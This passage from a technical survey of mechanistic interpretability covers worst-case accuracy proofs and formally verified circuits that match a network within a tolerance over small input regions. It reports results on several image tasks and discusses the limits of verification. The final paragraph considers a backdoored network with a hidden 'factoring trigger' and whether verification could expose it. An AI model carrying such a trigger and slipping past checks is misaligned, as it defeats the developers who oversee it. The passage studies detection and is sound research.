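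The main obstacle, shown in the bottom row, is that most of the leftover error in these networks is small and has no obvious structure. Such errors may mostly cancel, like the noise from inactive circuits, but a proof without information about their signs must cover the case where they all add up. Multiplying several approximated matrices also multiplies their worst-case errors, so the bound can become useless even when the real error is tiny. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. They suggest settling for arguments about typical errors, which would bring proofs closer to the estimates that the Alignment Research Center wants.

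Most of these bounds cover every possible input but only guarantee average accuracy. A bound of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong. A typical network fails on about 13,000, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. A proof that the network is right on every input would be stronger, but none exists for a network that sometimes makes mistakes.

Proofs also have to account for parts of a network that barely affect its output. In these transformers, one part of the attention calculation depends on a number's position, and setting it to zero changed the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%. An explanation based on ablation could omit this part, but a proof has to include a limit on how much it could lower accuracy.

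### Circuits with guarantees over regions

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply worst-case proofs to circuits. Instead of asking whether a circuit matches the network on average, they choose a region of inputs and require

|circuit's output − network's output| ≤ δ

for every input in the region, where δ is a fixed tolerance. Each region consists of small neighbourhoods around a few images. For handwritten digits, every pixel may change by up to 0.01.

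To check this, they connect the circuit and the full network to the same input and give the combined network to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. They start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove this. For comparison, they run the same procedure but check only the original images.

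| Task | Parts in network | Ordinary circuit: size | Ordinary circuits that hold throughout the region | Guaranteed circuit: size | Time to find guaranteed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs of objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

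The ordinary circuits took less than a second to find, but on every task more than half of them failed somewhere in the region. The failures were very close to images on which the circuits had passed. The guaranteed circuits held everywhere in their regions and weren't much larger. Their guarantee is about the circuit's output, unlike that of the certified circuits for recognising crocodiles, which was about which parts the method would select.

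Hadad and colleagues also allowed the parts outside the circuit to take any values they could have on inputs in the region, instead of setting them to zero. Only 38 to 58% of circuits found with zero ablation passed this test. The test is a worst-case version of resampling ablation. Like adversarial ablation, it detects circuits that work only with favorable replacement values.

The regions are very small, and with slightly larger ones the explanation can omit little of the network. When each pixel in the digit images could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average guaranteed circuit needed 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. None of the ordinary circuits held throughout these larger regions.

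Network size is another limit. The digit network has 10,479 weights, and the small language model that VPD decomposed has about 6,400 times as many. Exact verification can be very slow even for simple networks, so the researchers stopped each query after 45 seconds and left some unresolved cases out of the comparison. It is also unclear which region would be useful for text. An image looks the same after a slight change to every pixel, but users and attackers don't slightly change every word of a text.

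A guaranteed circuit is probably the strongest available justification for an explanation with a limited range, because it replaces an average over D with a claim about every input in a stated region. A researcher can discard the parts of the network outside the circuit because the verifier has shown that doing so changes the output by at most δ throughout that region. The same method would justify discarding flat directions if a verifier could show that removing them was harmless throughout the region. A zero in the Hessian wouldn't be enough, since it describes only small weight changes on the sampled inputs.

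However, a guarantee that the circuit agrees with the network doesn't show that the network is safe. To show safety, the verifier would have to prove that no input in the region leads to a harmful output. It could never prove this for the network with the factoring trigger if the region included the factors, because the claim would be false. That failure could warn a developer who didn't know the factors. But the verifier could also fail on a harmless network whose leftover errors were too complicated to bound, and the developer might not be able to tell which had happened.
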